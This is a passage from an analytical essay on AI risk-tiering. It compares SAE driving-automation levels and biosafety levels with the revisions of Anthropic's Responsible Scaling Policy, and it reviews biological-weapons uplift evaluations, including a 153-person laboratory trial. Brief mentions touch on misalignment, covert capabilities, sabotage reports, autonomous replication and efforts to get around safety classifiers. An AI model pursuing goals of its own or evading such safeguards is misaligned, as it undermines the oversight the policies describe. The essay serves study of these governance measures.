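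That change affected which level some vehicles belonged to. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, describes a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. The feature is at Level 3 if someone in a control room steers the car around the vehicle with a joystick, and at Level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car drives itself around. Such a clarification can change a feature's level without any change to the car. Readers can find these clarifications easily because SAE International prints a bar in the margin beside each technical revision. Most of the AI companies in Zhu's study gave readers no similar help in finding changes.

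Companies also invented their own levels. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), an SAE magazine, traces the unofficial term "Level 2+" to large parts suppliers. *Leveling Up* (2019), a post by the chipmaker NVIDIA, used the term for a system that can change lanes and merge while the driver remains responsible, and included voice and gesture recognition in the definition. By October 2026 there was also a "Level 2++", which appears in Carscoops' *Fiat And Maserati Introduce Level 2++ Hands-Free Driving Prototypes* (2026).

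Wendling rejects such labels, writing, "There are no in-betweens!" In her view, either the person has to watch the road or the system does, and a car that drives itself except when it makes a mistake still needs a driver who pays attention. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but it is Level 2 because it doesn't guarantee a warning when something goes wrong.

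The labels persist partly because carmakers have reasons to avoid Level 3. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) explains that the manufacturer, rather than the driver, is liable while a Level 3 system is in use. Level 3 also costs more and works in fewer places. BMW is withdrawing its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two models, while both companies sell more advanced Level 2 features. A carmaker can offer most of the convenience of Level 3 without taking on the liability, and use the plus sign to advertise how close its system is to Level 3.

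The plus sign in "Level 2+" can obscure whether the driver has to watch the road, which is the most important safety distinction and one the official scale already makes. There is still a case for defining the term officially, since cars are already sold under that name and drivers may pay less attention once they stop steering.

AI developers have a similar incentive to stop just short of a tier that requires expensive safeguards, but they have less control over where they stop. A carmaker can decide that the driver must keep watching, whereas training an AI model to write better software may also make it better at hacking.

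### Germs and laboratories

Microbiologists grade organisms by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. Organisms in Risk Group 1 rarely make healthy adults ill, while those in Risk Group 4 cause serious disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. Biosafety levels cover a laboratory's procedures, equipment and building. At Biosafety Level 1, staff can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. At Level 4, where they may work with the Ebola virus, they wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the virus inside sealed cabinets.

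An organism's risk group and its laboratory's biosafety level often match, but they don't have to. American guidelines place HIV in Risk Group 3, yet hospital laboratories routinely test blood for it at Biosafety Level 2, because the main dangers in that work are needles and splashes. Growing the virus in large or concentrated quantities calls for Level 3. Laboratories choose the level through a risk assessment, which considers both the organism and the planned work. In 2020 the World Health Organization went further in its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, basing precautions on that assessment instead of a fixed match between risk groups and laboratory levels.

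Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels. A risk group resembles a capability threshold, and a biosafety level resembles a safeguard standard. Distinguishing thresholds from standards helps explain why the same model may need different protections when used by a few vetted researchers than when used by the public.

The analogy is weaker in other respects. Doctors know what Ebola does because it has infected people, whereas the worst harms that AI frameworks describe haven't happened. A containment laboratory is also meant to keep the organism inside, while an AI company makes money by giving millions of people access to its model, so its safeguards have to work while those people are using the model.

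### When the thing graded changes within months

All three older scales grade things that change slowly. The Ebola virus, for example, stays in the same risk group from year to year. The DSM-5 field trials ran for seven to ten months, as part of a revision that took more than ten years. Their findings on depression remained useful because the patients who came to clinics afterwards had much the same illness.

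AI models change much faster. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra came out within months of each other, and their scores on ARC-AGI-3 were far apart. A developer would probably replace the model being tested before a ten-month trial of a tier ended. The tests might also have become too easy by then, as Cybench did.

Repeated assessments are easier to compare for an AI model than for a psychiatric patient, who may recover between interviews or remember the first one. A model's weights can be kept unchanged, so two teams can test identical copies on the same day, as often as they like. Developers could use older models to find out within weeks whether outside teams apply a definition consistently. However, agreement would probably be highest on models far from the threshold, and the models close to it are usually the newest, which assessors have had the least time to study.

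## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the meaning of "AI Safety Level" (ASL) changed twice. The term first meant a class of models together with the protections they needed, then only the protections, and finally only the protections that Anthropic already had in place. The table draws on the changelog in version 3.4 and on Anthropic's page of policy updates.

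| Version | What "ASL" meant | Main changes | Reason Anthropic gave | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | A class of models and its protections | First version | – | – |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A set of protections | Separate capability thresholds; a written case instead of fixed tests; looser testing rules | Protections should match specific abilities; fixed methods go out of date | Definition, tests, standard of evidence, consequences |
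| 2.1, March 2025 | As in 2.0 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two AI research thresholds instead of one | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Definition |
| 2.2, May 2025 | As in 2.0, but ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | Insiders with access to the weights fall outside the standard | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question | Consequences |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Protections already in place | No higher tiers; company plans separate from advice to the industry | One company can't meet the higher tiers alone | Definition, standard of evidence, consequences |
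| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause | Readers found the wording unclear | Definition |
| 3.2, April 2026 | As in 3.0 | An outside trust can request external reviews | None in the changelog | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | As in 3.0 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat more closely | Definition |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0 | New AI research threshold; fewer staff see full risk reports | The threshold was hard to put into practice; the company had grown | Definition |

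### From classes of models to sets of protections

In version 1.0, labels such as "ASL-2" and "ASL-3" referred both to models and to the protections those models needed. Anthropic separated the two meanings in version 2.0 so that it could match protections to particular abilities. Each ASL Standard consisted of deployment protections against misuse and security protections against theft of the model's weights.

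Anthropic's version 2.2 set different requirements for different capabilities, which a single label for the whole model could not have expressed. A model that reached CBRN-3, the threshold for helping novices with weapons, needed both halves of ASL-3. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed only the security half, along with a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

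Version 2.0 also required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, where it had previously used tests specified in advance. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger alarms too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. The change probably improved validity, since a written case can use any relevant evidence. But it may have harmed reliability, because two careful readers may disagree about whether a written case is convincing, while another team can rerun a fixed test and compare scores.

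By version 2.2 the procedure had several steps. Anthropic first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. The test for this was a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements to the model after its main training. If the model qualified, staff had to:

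1. identify the most likely and most serious threats;
2. test the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities;
3. show that attackers with realistic resources could not get dangerous results from it;
4. forecast how much its results might improve before the next full test.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the evidence showed that the model was far enough below the thresholds. If it didn't, the policy required Anthropic to act as though the model had crossed them, a precautionary designation that put the burden of proof on the company.

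Other changes in version 2.0 loosened the policy. Version 1.0 had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic had since decided that this ability was less dangerous at that level than it first thought, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led to more testing and faster preparation but no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically. It also dropped the requirement that ASL-2 security protect against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on that model's answers.

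Anthropic also widened an exception that later became important. According to GovAI, version 1.0 let the company loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, the company could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The changelog for version 2.0 doesn't include this among its eleven notable changes. In version 2.2 the exception is in a footnote.

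### Four lapses under version 1.0

When version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1.0:

- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the extra time had improved its elicitation.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first. It considered the new tasks a better test of work that takes an expert two to eight hours.
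- Some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the model as a result.
- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

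Anthropic wanted a buffer between a model's current abilities and dangerous ones. If a model would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, a developer that tests again after every fourfold increase should notice the danger in time. Without that buffer, a model could pass one test and become dangerous before the next.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. This is easy to accept for the three-day delay, but the gaps in elicitation and the missing buffer matter more because both weaken the evidence that a model is below a capability threshold.

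In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the rule. It extended the interval between evaluations to six months, clarified the ambiguous passage about tasks, and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. In the fourth case, it began tracking the elicitation gaps. The changes are defensible, since nobody could make the precise predictions that the buffer required. But the new policy allowed some of the practices that had breached the old one, so better compliance after October 2024 would not by itself show that Anthropic's testing had improved.

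### A narrower ASL-3 and an undefined ASL-4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) added capability thresholds above those that required ASL-3. Anthropic expected the highest ones to require ASL-4 but left most of ASL-4 to be defined in a future update. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, on the grounds that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. This is plausible, but it is also an argument against having numbered levels at all. The change was also convenient for Anthropic, which first activated ASL-3 two months later and would have needed tests for ASL-4 by then under the old commitment.

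In May 2025, the month of that activation, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The excluded insiders were the ones best placed to steal a model, though ASL-3 still had to guard against other employees.

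Anthropic argued that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that such people are more likely to find a jailbreak that works on everything than to get stolen weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights, and that the threat behind its AI research threshold generally didn't depend on theft. The comparison of likelihoods is reasonable, but it only weakly supports disregarding insiders, because one employee who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded model. The revision lowered what "ASL-3" guaranteed without changing the label.

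Version 2.2 also gave two descriptions of the weapons ability that required ASL-3. The main table referred to helping novices "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix referred to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that could help with production but not deployment would meet the appendix's description but arguably not the table's.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) discusses the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which had structured the policy, in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". According to the appendix in version 3.4, Anthropic still uses the term for the protections on its existing models but finds lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". "ASL-3 protections" now means the measures Anthropic has in place, or others at least as robust, and the policy no longer has an ASL-4.

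Anthropic replaced its ladder of safety levels with a table that lists, for each threshold, its own plans and what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for automated AI research, for example, it recommends that developers have security roughly equal to Security Level 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND, which would protect model weights from theft by states. GovAI equates this with the ASL-4 security that Anthropic had earlier committed to reaching itself. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold is to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and safeguards, and publish reports.

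Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause training. In version 2.2, it described its policy as a public promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without protections that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't immediately meet the ASL-3 standard, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

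Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay development or deployment in only two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
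- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.

If even one close rival has poor protections, neither condition holds and Anthropic has no duty to delay, though this is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic may still pause voluntarily, as it stated explicitly in version 3.1 after readers asked for clarification.

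A less conspicuous change is that Version 3.4 no longer has the rule that Anthropic must treat a model as above a threshold unless it can show otherwise. Anthropic instead says in its reports whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, and the threshold for automated AI research counts as met if the company determines that it is. Anthropic can therefore wait for evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas before it needed evidence that the model had not.

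Anthropic gave readers less help identifying the changes in version 3.0 than in most minor revisions. As of July 2026, its list of versions offered marked-up comparisons for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The changelog entry for 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to an announcement, which explains Anthropic's reasoning at length. But the announcement never uses the word "pause", even though Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, called the retreat from implied pause commitments its biggest change.

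### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

To compensate, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. One, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months. It assesses how much risk remains from each threat after protections and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. It covers all publicly deployed models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (harmful aims of the model's own) or automated research. Under version 3.4, if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models make the risk unavoidable, Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with some powers over the company.

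In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, the chapter on misalignment rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The chapter then lists ways the argument could be wrong and includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Readers can dispute any of these claims more easily than a bare label such as "ASL-3". But a report has no fixed consequence, so readers who reject the same claim may disagree about what should follow.

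Anthropic writes these reports about itself, so outside review matters. Version 3.4 requires one only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and also omits so much that outsiders can't properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is "highly capable". Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

METR examined one chapter of the August report, with access to a private version and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Under the rule in version 2.2, that doubt would probably have been enough for Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed.

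Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote about METR's accompanying study of the pace of research that "we redacted a lot", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies speed up.

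The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of safety goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. By April 2026 it had completed two, launching some ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention. A more demanding goal concerned its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around its chemical and biological safeguards. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that does this at least as well as all the bounty's participants. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties that had run from April to September.

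The bug-bounty goal is more informative than a promise to launch a project because it includes a comparison that could have gone badly. Still, Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's first argument is that a single company may be unable to meet the higher tiers. It cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to comply with, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It deserves some credit for this decision, because an ASL-4 without meaningful requirements would have misled people more than having no ASL-4.

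Its second argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument's strength depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier and on how others would react to a pause. Every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

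Anthropic's third argument, which GovAI reports and Karnofsky has defended at length, is that costly triggers discourage a company from declaring that it has reached a threshold. The logic is easy to write down. Let p be the chance that a model has really crossed, C the cost to the company of declaring that it has, and L the loss the company expects if it wrongly treats a dangerous model as safe. A company that considers only its own interests will declare if

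p × L > C, or p > C / L.

Suppose L is $2 billion. If declaring costs $100 million, the company will declare once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model has crossed. If declaring means a pause that costs $1 billion, it will wait until the chance exceeds 50%. With the same definition and tests, the company waits for ten times the probability because declaring is ten times as expensive. Carmakers that keep their systems at Level 2 to avoid liability respond to a similar incentive.

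Requiring weaker safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold is only one way to reduce a developer's incentive to delay declaring that it has. An outside assessor who doesn't have to implement the safeguards would have much less reason to delay, and the safeguards could stay as strong as before. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until they do, weaker requirements may produce more honest declarations but less protection.

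There is little public evidence that the old policy distorted Anthropic's verdicts. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. This looks like a case where the burden of the requirements triggered by crossing the threshold could affect the verdict. However, Anthropic also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which covered much of what crossing the threshold would have required.

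Critics such as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz object that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the footnote in version 2.2 had always allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor behaved badly. But someone who read the summary would have learned of this exception only by reaching the footnote, near the end of the policy. Even Anthropic now writes that its previous policy committed it to keeping risk acceptable "without regard to" what other developers did. The critics' reading was therefore natural, and Anthropic had done little to correct it.

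Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They still think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a real pause would have been a more credible warning to governments than a report concluding that risk is too high. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In their view, Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring board approval before it deploys very capable models.

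Several considerations changed Williams and Freund's minds. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they valued its commitment to do so less than other critics did. Keeping the commitment and then invoking the exception would have encouraged the company to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match any clearly better measure that a competitor adopts at similar cost. Williams and Freund particularly value the Risk Reports, because no other frontier company explained in a structured way why it was going ahead with its models, including internal ones.

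Their conclusion seems fair as a judgement on the text, but they made their overall verdict depend on what Anthropic and other companies did next. They had also argued that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. Because Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, his proposal partly meets the criticism.

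Anthropic made the first major declaration under the new policy that same month. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated in a share prospectus amended on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. According to a document published a day earlier, its newest released model had not met the threshold. The early declaration is consistent with the argument about costly triggers, which implies that companies will declare sooner when doing so is less burdensome. But a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks promptly, so one declaration isn't enough to tell which incentive was responsible.

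## The biological weapons thresholds and the problem of ruling a model out

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. It was unsure whether the model had reached CBRN-3, the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did much the same two months later with its own threshold for biology and chemistry. Neither company could tell from its test results whether its model had reached the threshold.

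### From "significantly help" to a pass mark

Anthropic clarified some of the threshold's terms in the system card for Opus 4, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. A person with basic training might have an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The model's help is compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2023. To qualify, a model has to guide the person through a long process whose steps often fail, and answering one dangerous question is not enough. Anthropic did not define "significantly" in general, but it set a cut-off for most of its tests.

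| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| People plan a weapon with and without the model | 2.8× uplift or less is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant added risk | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 | below 50% rules the model out; above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | same | 72% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | the experts' average of 22.1% | above |
| Questions on biological weapons | better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
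| Four sets of questions on laboratory work | human level on all four | human level on three |

The results conflict, and the card gives no rule for combining them. Opus 4 would have crossed the threshold if reaching the cutoff on any one test were enough, but not if it had to reach the cutoff on all of them. The first rule would also have put the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 over the threshold, because it had already beaten the virologists. Anthropic instead made an overall judgement and discounted some of the tests. It considered the troubleshooting questions too easy to still be informative, and the weapons questions unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

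Nearly all the public evidence was about biology, even though the threshold covers four kinds of weapon. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic doesn't publish those results.

### A ratio below the cut-off

The planning trial matches the threshold's wording most closely, because it measures what people achieve with the model's help. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, which gives the ratio of 2.53. A group using Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time,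 averaged 42%, or 1.70 times the internet group's score.

Opus 4's ratio was below the lower cut-off of 2.8, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still concluded that the ratio was too close to 2.8 to rule out the threshold. This was sensible, because a small change in the internet group's average would have raised the ratio to the cut-off. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have given exactly 2.8. In a group of nine, one person scoring 23 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

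The upper cut-off is odder because it may have been impossible to reach. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI of eight companies' tests, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that five times the internet group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic doesn't say whether scores can exceed 100%. If they can't, no model could have reached 5× against that group, however dangerous it was. Ho and Berg also objected that readers can't tell where the figures of 2.8 and 5 came from.

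The trial also doesn't match the threshold, because the tools of 2023 include that year's chatbots, which the internet group didn't have. This probably made little difference. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment with a similar design, in which people using chatbots didn't write statistically significantly better attack plans than people using the internet alone.

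Anthropic reached the opposite verdict on Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2 safeguards, weaker than those it applied to Opus 4. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two long virology tasks, above the 50% cut-off for ruling a model out. This time Anthropic emphasised that the scores were below 80%, the cut-off for ruling a model in. Both verdicts may well be right, since Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4 after days of questioning. But another team could not have worked out either verdict from the published cut-offs alone, because Opus 4 had a planning result in the acceptable range and Sonnet 4's virology results were in the uncertain range.

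Few companies published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed only Anthropic as having run a trial with human participants, although Ho and Berg mention an earlier one for Meta's Llama 3. One company's model is also rarely put through another company's tests. Nobody outside the companies knew, for instance, how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

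### The two designations of 2025

Anthropic had decided to use the stronger safeguards before it finished testing Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did so after releasing Sonnet 3.7, when it saw that later models might soon reach the threshold. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to need time to fix their faults. The test results gave it a further reason, as did outside testers who reported that Opus 4 behaved in a fundamentally different way from any model they had tried.

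The most visible protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* also describes more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because model weights are very large files, these limits would make stealing them slower and easier to detect.

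Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the decision in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, he said, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out." Anthropic added that it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests cleared it.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. According to the system card, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution.

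The two similar designations rest on different thresholds. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic compares it with those of 2023, which included the first widely used chatbots, so its baseline is a little harder to exceed. OpenAI's threshold concerns creating a known threat, while Anthropic's main wording also requires help with deploying the weapon. A model could therefore be High at OpenAI and below CBRN-3 at Anthropic even if both companies agreed on every test result.

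A precautionary designation lets a company decide what to do before it knows whether the model is dangerous. This is its main advantage, because the clearest proof that a model can help a terrorist would be a successful attack that used it. The designation also gives the developer a reason to test thoroughly, since only thorough tests would let it avoid the safeguards. If safeguards instead start only once someone shows that a model has crossed the threshold, a developer can avoid them by testing badly or not at all. Ho and Berg found no published information on biological testing from four of the eight companies they examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

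The weakness of a provisional designation is that, once the safeguards are running, the developer has little reason to find out whether the model meets the threshold. Anthropic described its designation of Opus 4 as provisional, but by July 2026 its policy was to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, with no plan to relax them. That is reasonable for newer and stronger models, but it leaves open whether Opus 4 ever met the threshold.

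### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it wrote that it was in a "zone of ambiguity" because its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but those results weren't enough to determine how dangerous the models were.

Some invented figures show why a pass is so uninformative. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass a quick test 99% of the time, while a knowledgeable but harmless one would pass 80% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to

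(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 24%.

More tests of the same sort would help little, because a model that knows enough to pass one will usually pass the others. Yet companies rely heavily on such tests. Ho and Berg found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Ho and Berg describe two objections that written tests can't answer. One is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words. The other is that making a weapon takes equipment and facilities that are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. They thought both objections had some merit but didn't remove the concern, partly because many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to develop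 biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger either.

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory experiment in which eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. If novices succeed without AI, a model has little room to improve their results, so the experiment provided little evidence about uplift. But it suggested that a lack of hands-on skill may protect the public less than many experts had assumed, at least for simple procedures.

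Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case. When Anterola and colleagues applied their expected-harm formula to cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found the biological evidence too thin to support a minimum threshold for the industry.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

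A large experiment in a real laboratory seemed the best way to resolve this problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring such a study through the Forum.

Researchers had 153 people work alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone received goals but no instructions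 for five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

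The interval is so wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or 17% of its members, for the difference to be statistically significant. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

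Other results leaned towards AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled data from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis carries less weight than the planned one because it was designed after the fact, but it uses more of the data.

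These results don't show that the models were dangerous. The pooled interval is consistent with no effect, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants with AI also lost confidence in it between weeks two and eight.

The trial does not prove that the models are safe, even though Opus 4 was among those used and the top of the interval, 2.62, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. The estimate applies to a single typical task, and a weapon would take many, so modest gains could compound. The participants had only four hours' training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A determined person with more time might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials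 and presented the work as separate tasks, which removed several obstacles that a real attacker would face.

A ratio is also hard to interpret without the success rate it multiplies. An uplift of 1.4 adds 2.6 percentage points to a 6.6% chance of success but almost nothing to a one-in-a-million chance. To judge a model from the trial's result, a developer would have to state which success rate it assumes and how large an increase it would accept.

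The models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared on February 18, 2026. Anthropic had released its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 eight days earlier, while the trial's participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. A finding of large uplift would still have helped to rule in later models, because stronger successors would very probably provide at least as much. But a finding of little or no uplift applies only to the models tested, so slow experiments can hardly ever rule out later ones. Hong and colleagues recommend measuring intermediate steps, which would at least provide more information from each trial before the next models arrive.

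### Known weapons and novel ones

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its CBRN thresholds with two that cover only chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers non-novel weapons. It mostly repeats CBRN-3 but adds the condition that the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, covers novel weapons. GovAI notes that Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections at both.

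The higher threshold has changed more than the lower one:

| Date | Whom the model helps | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (CBRN-4) | moderately resourced state programmes | substantially improve their ability to develop weapons |
| February 2026 | moderately resourced teams with expert backing | assist them |
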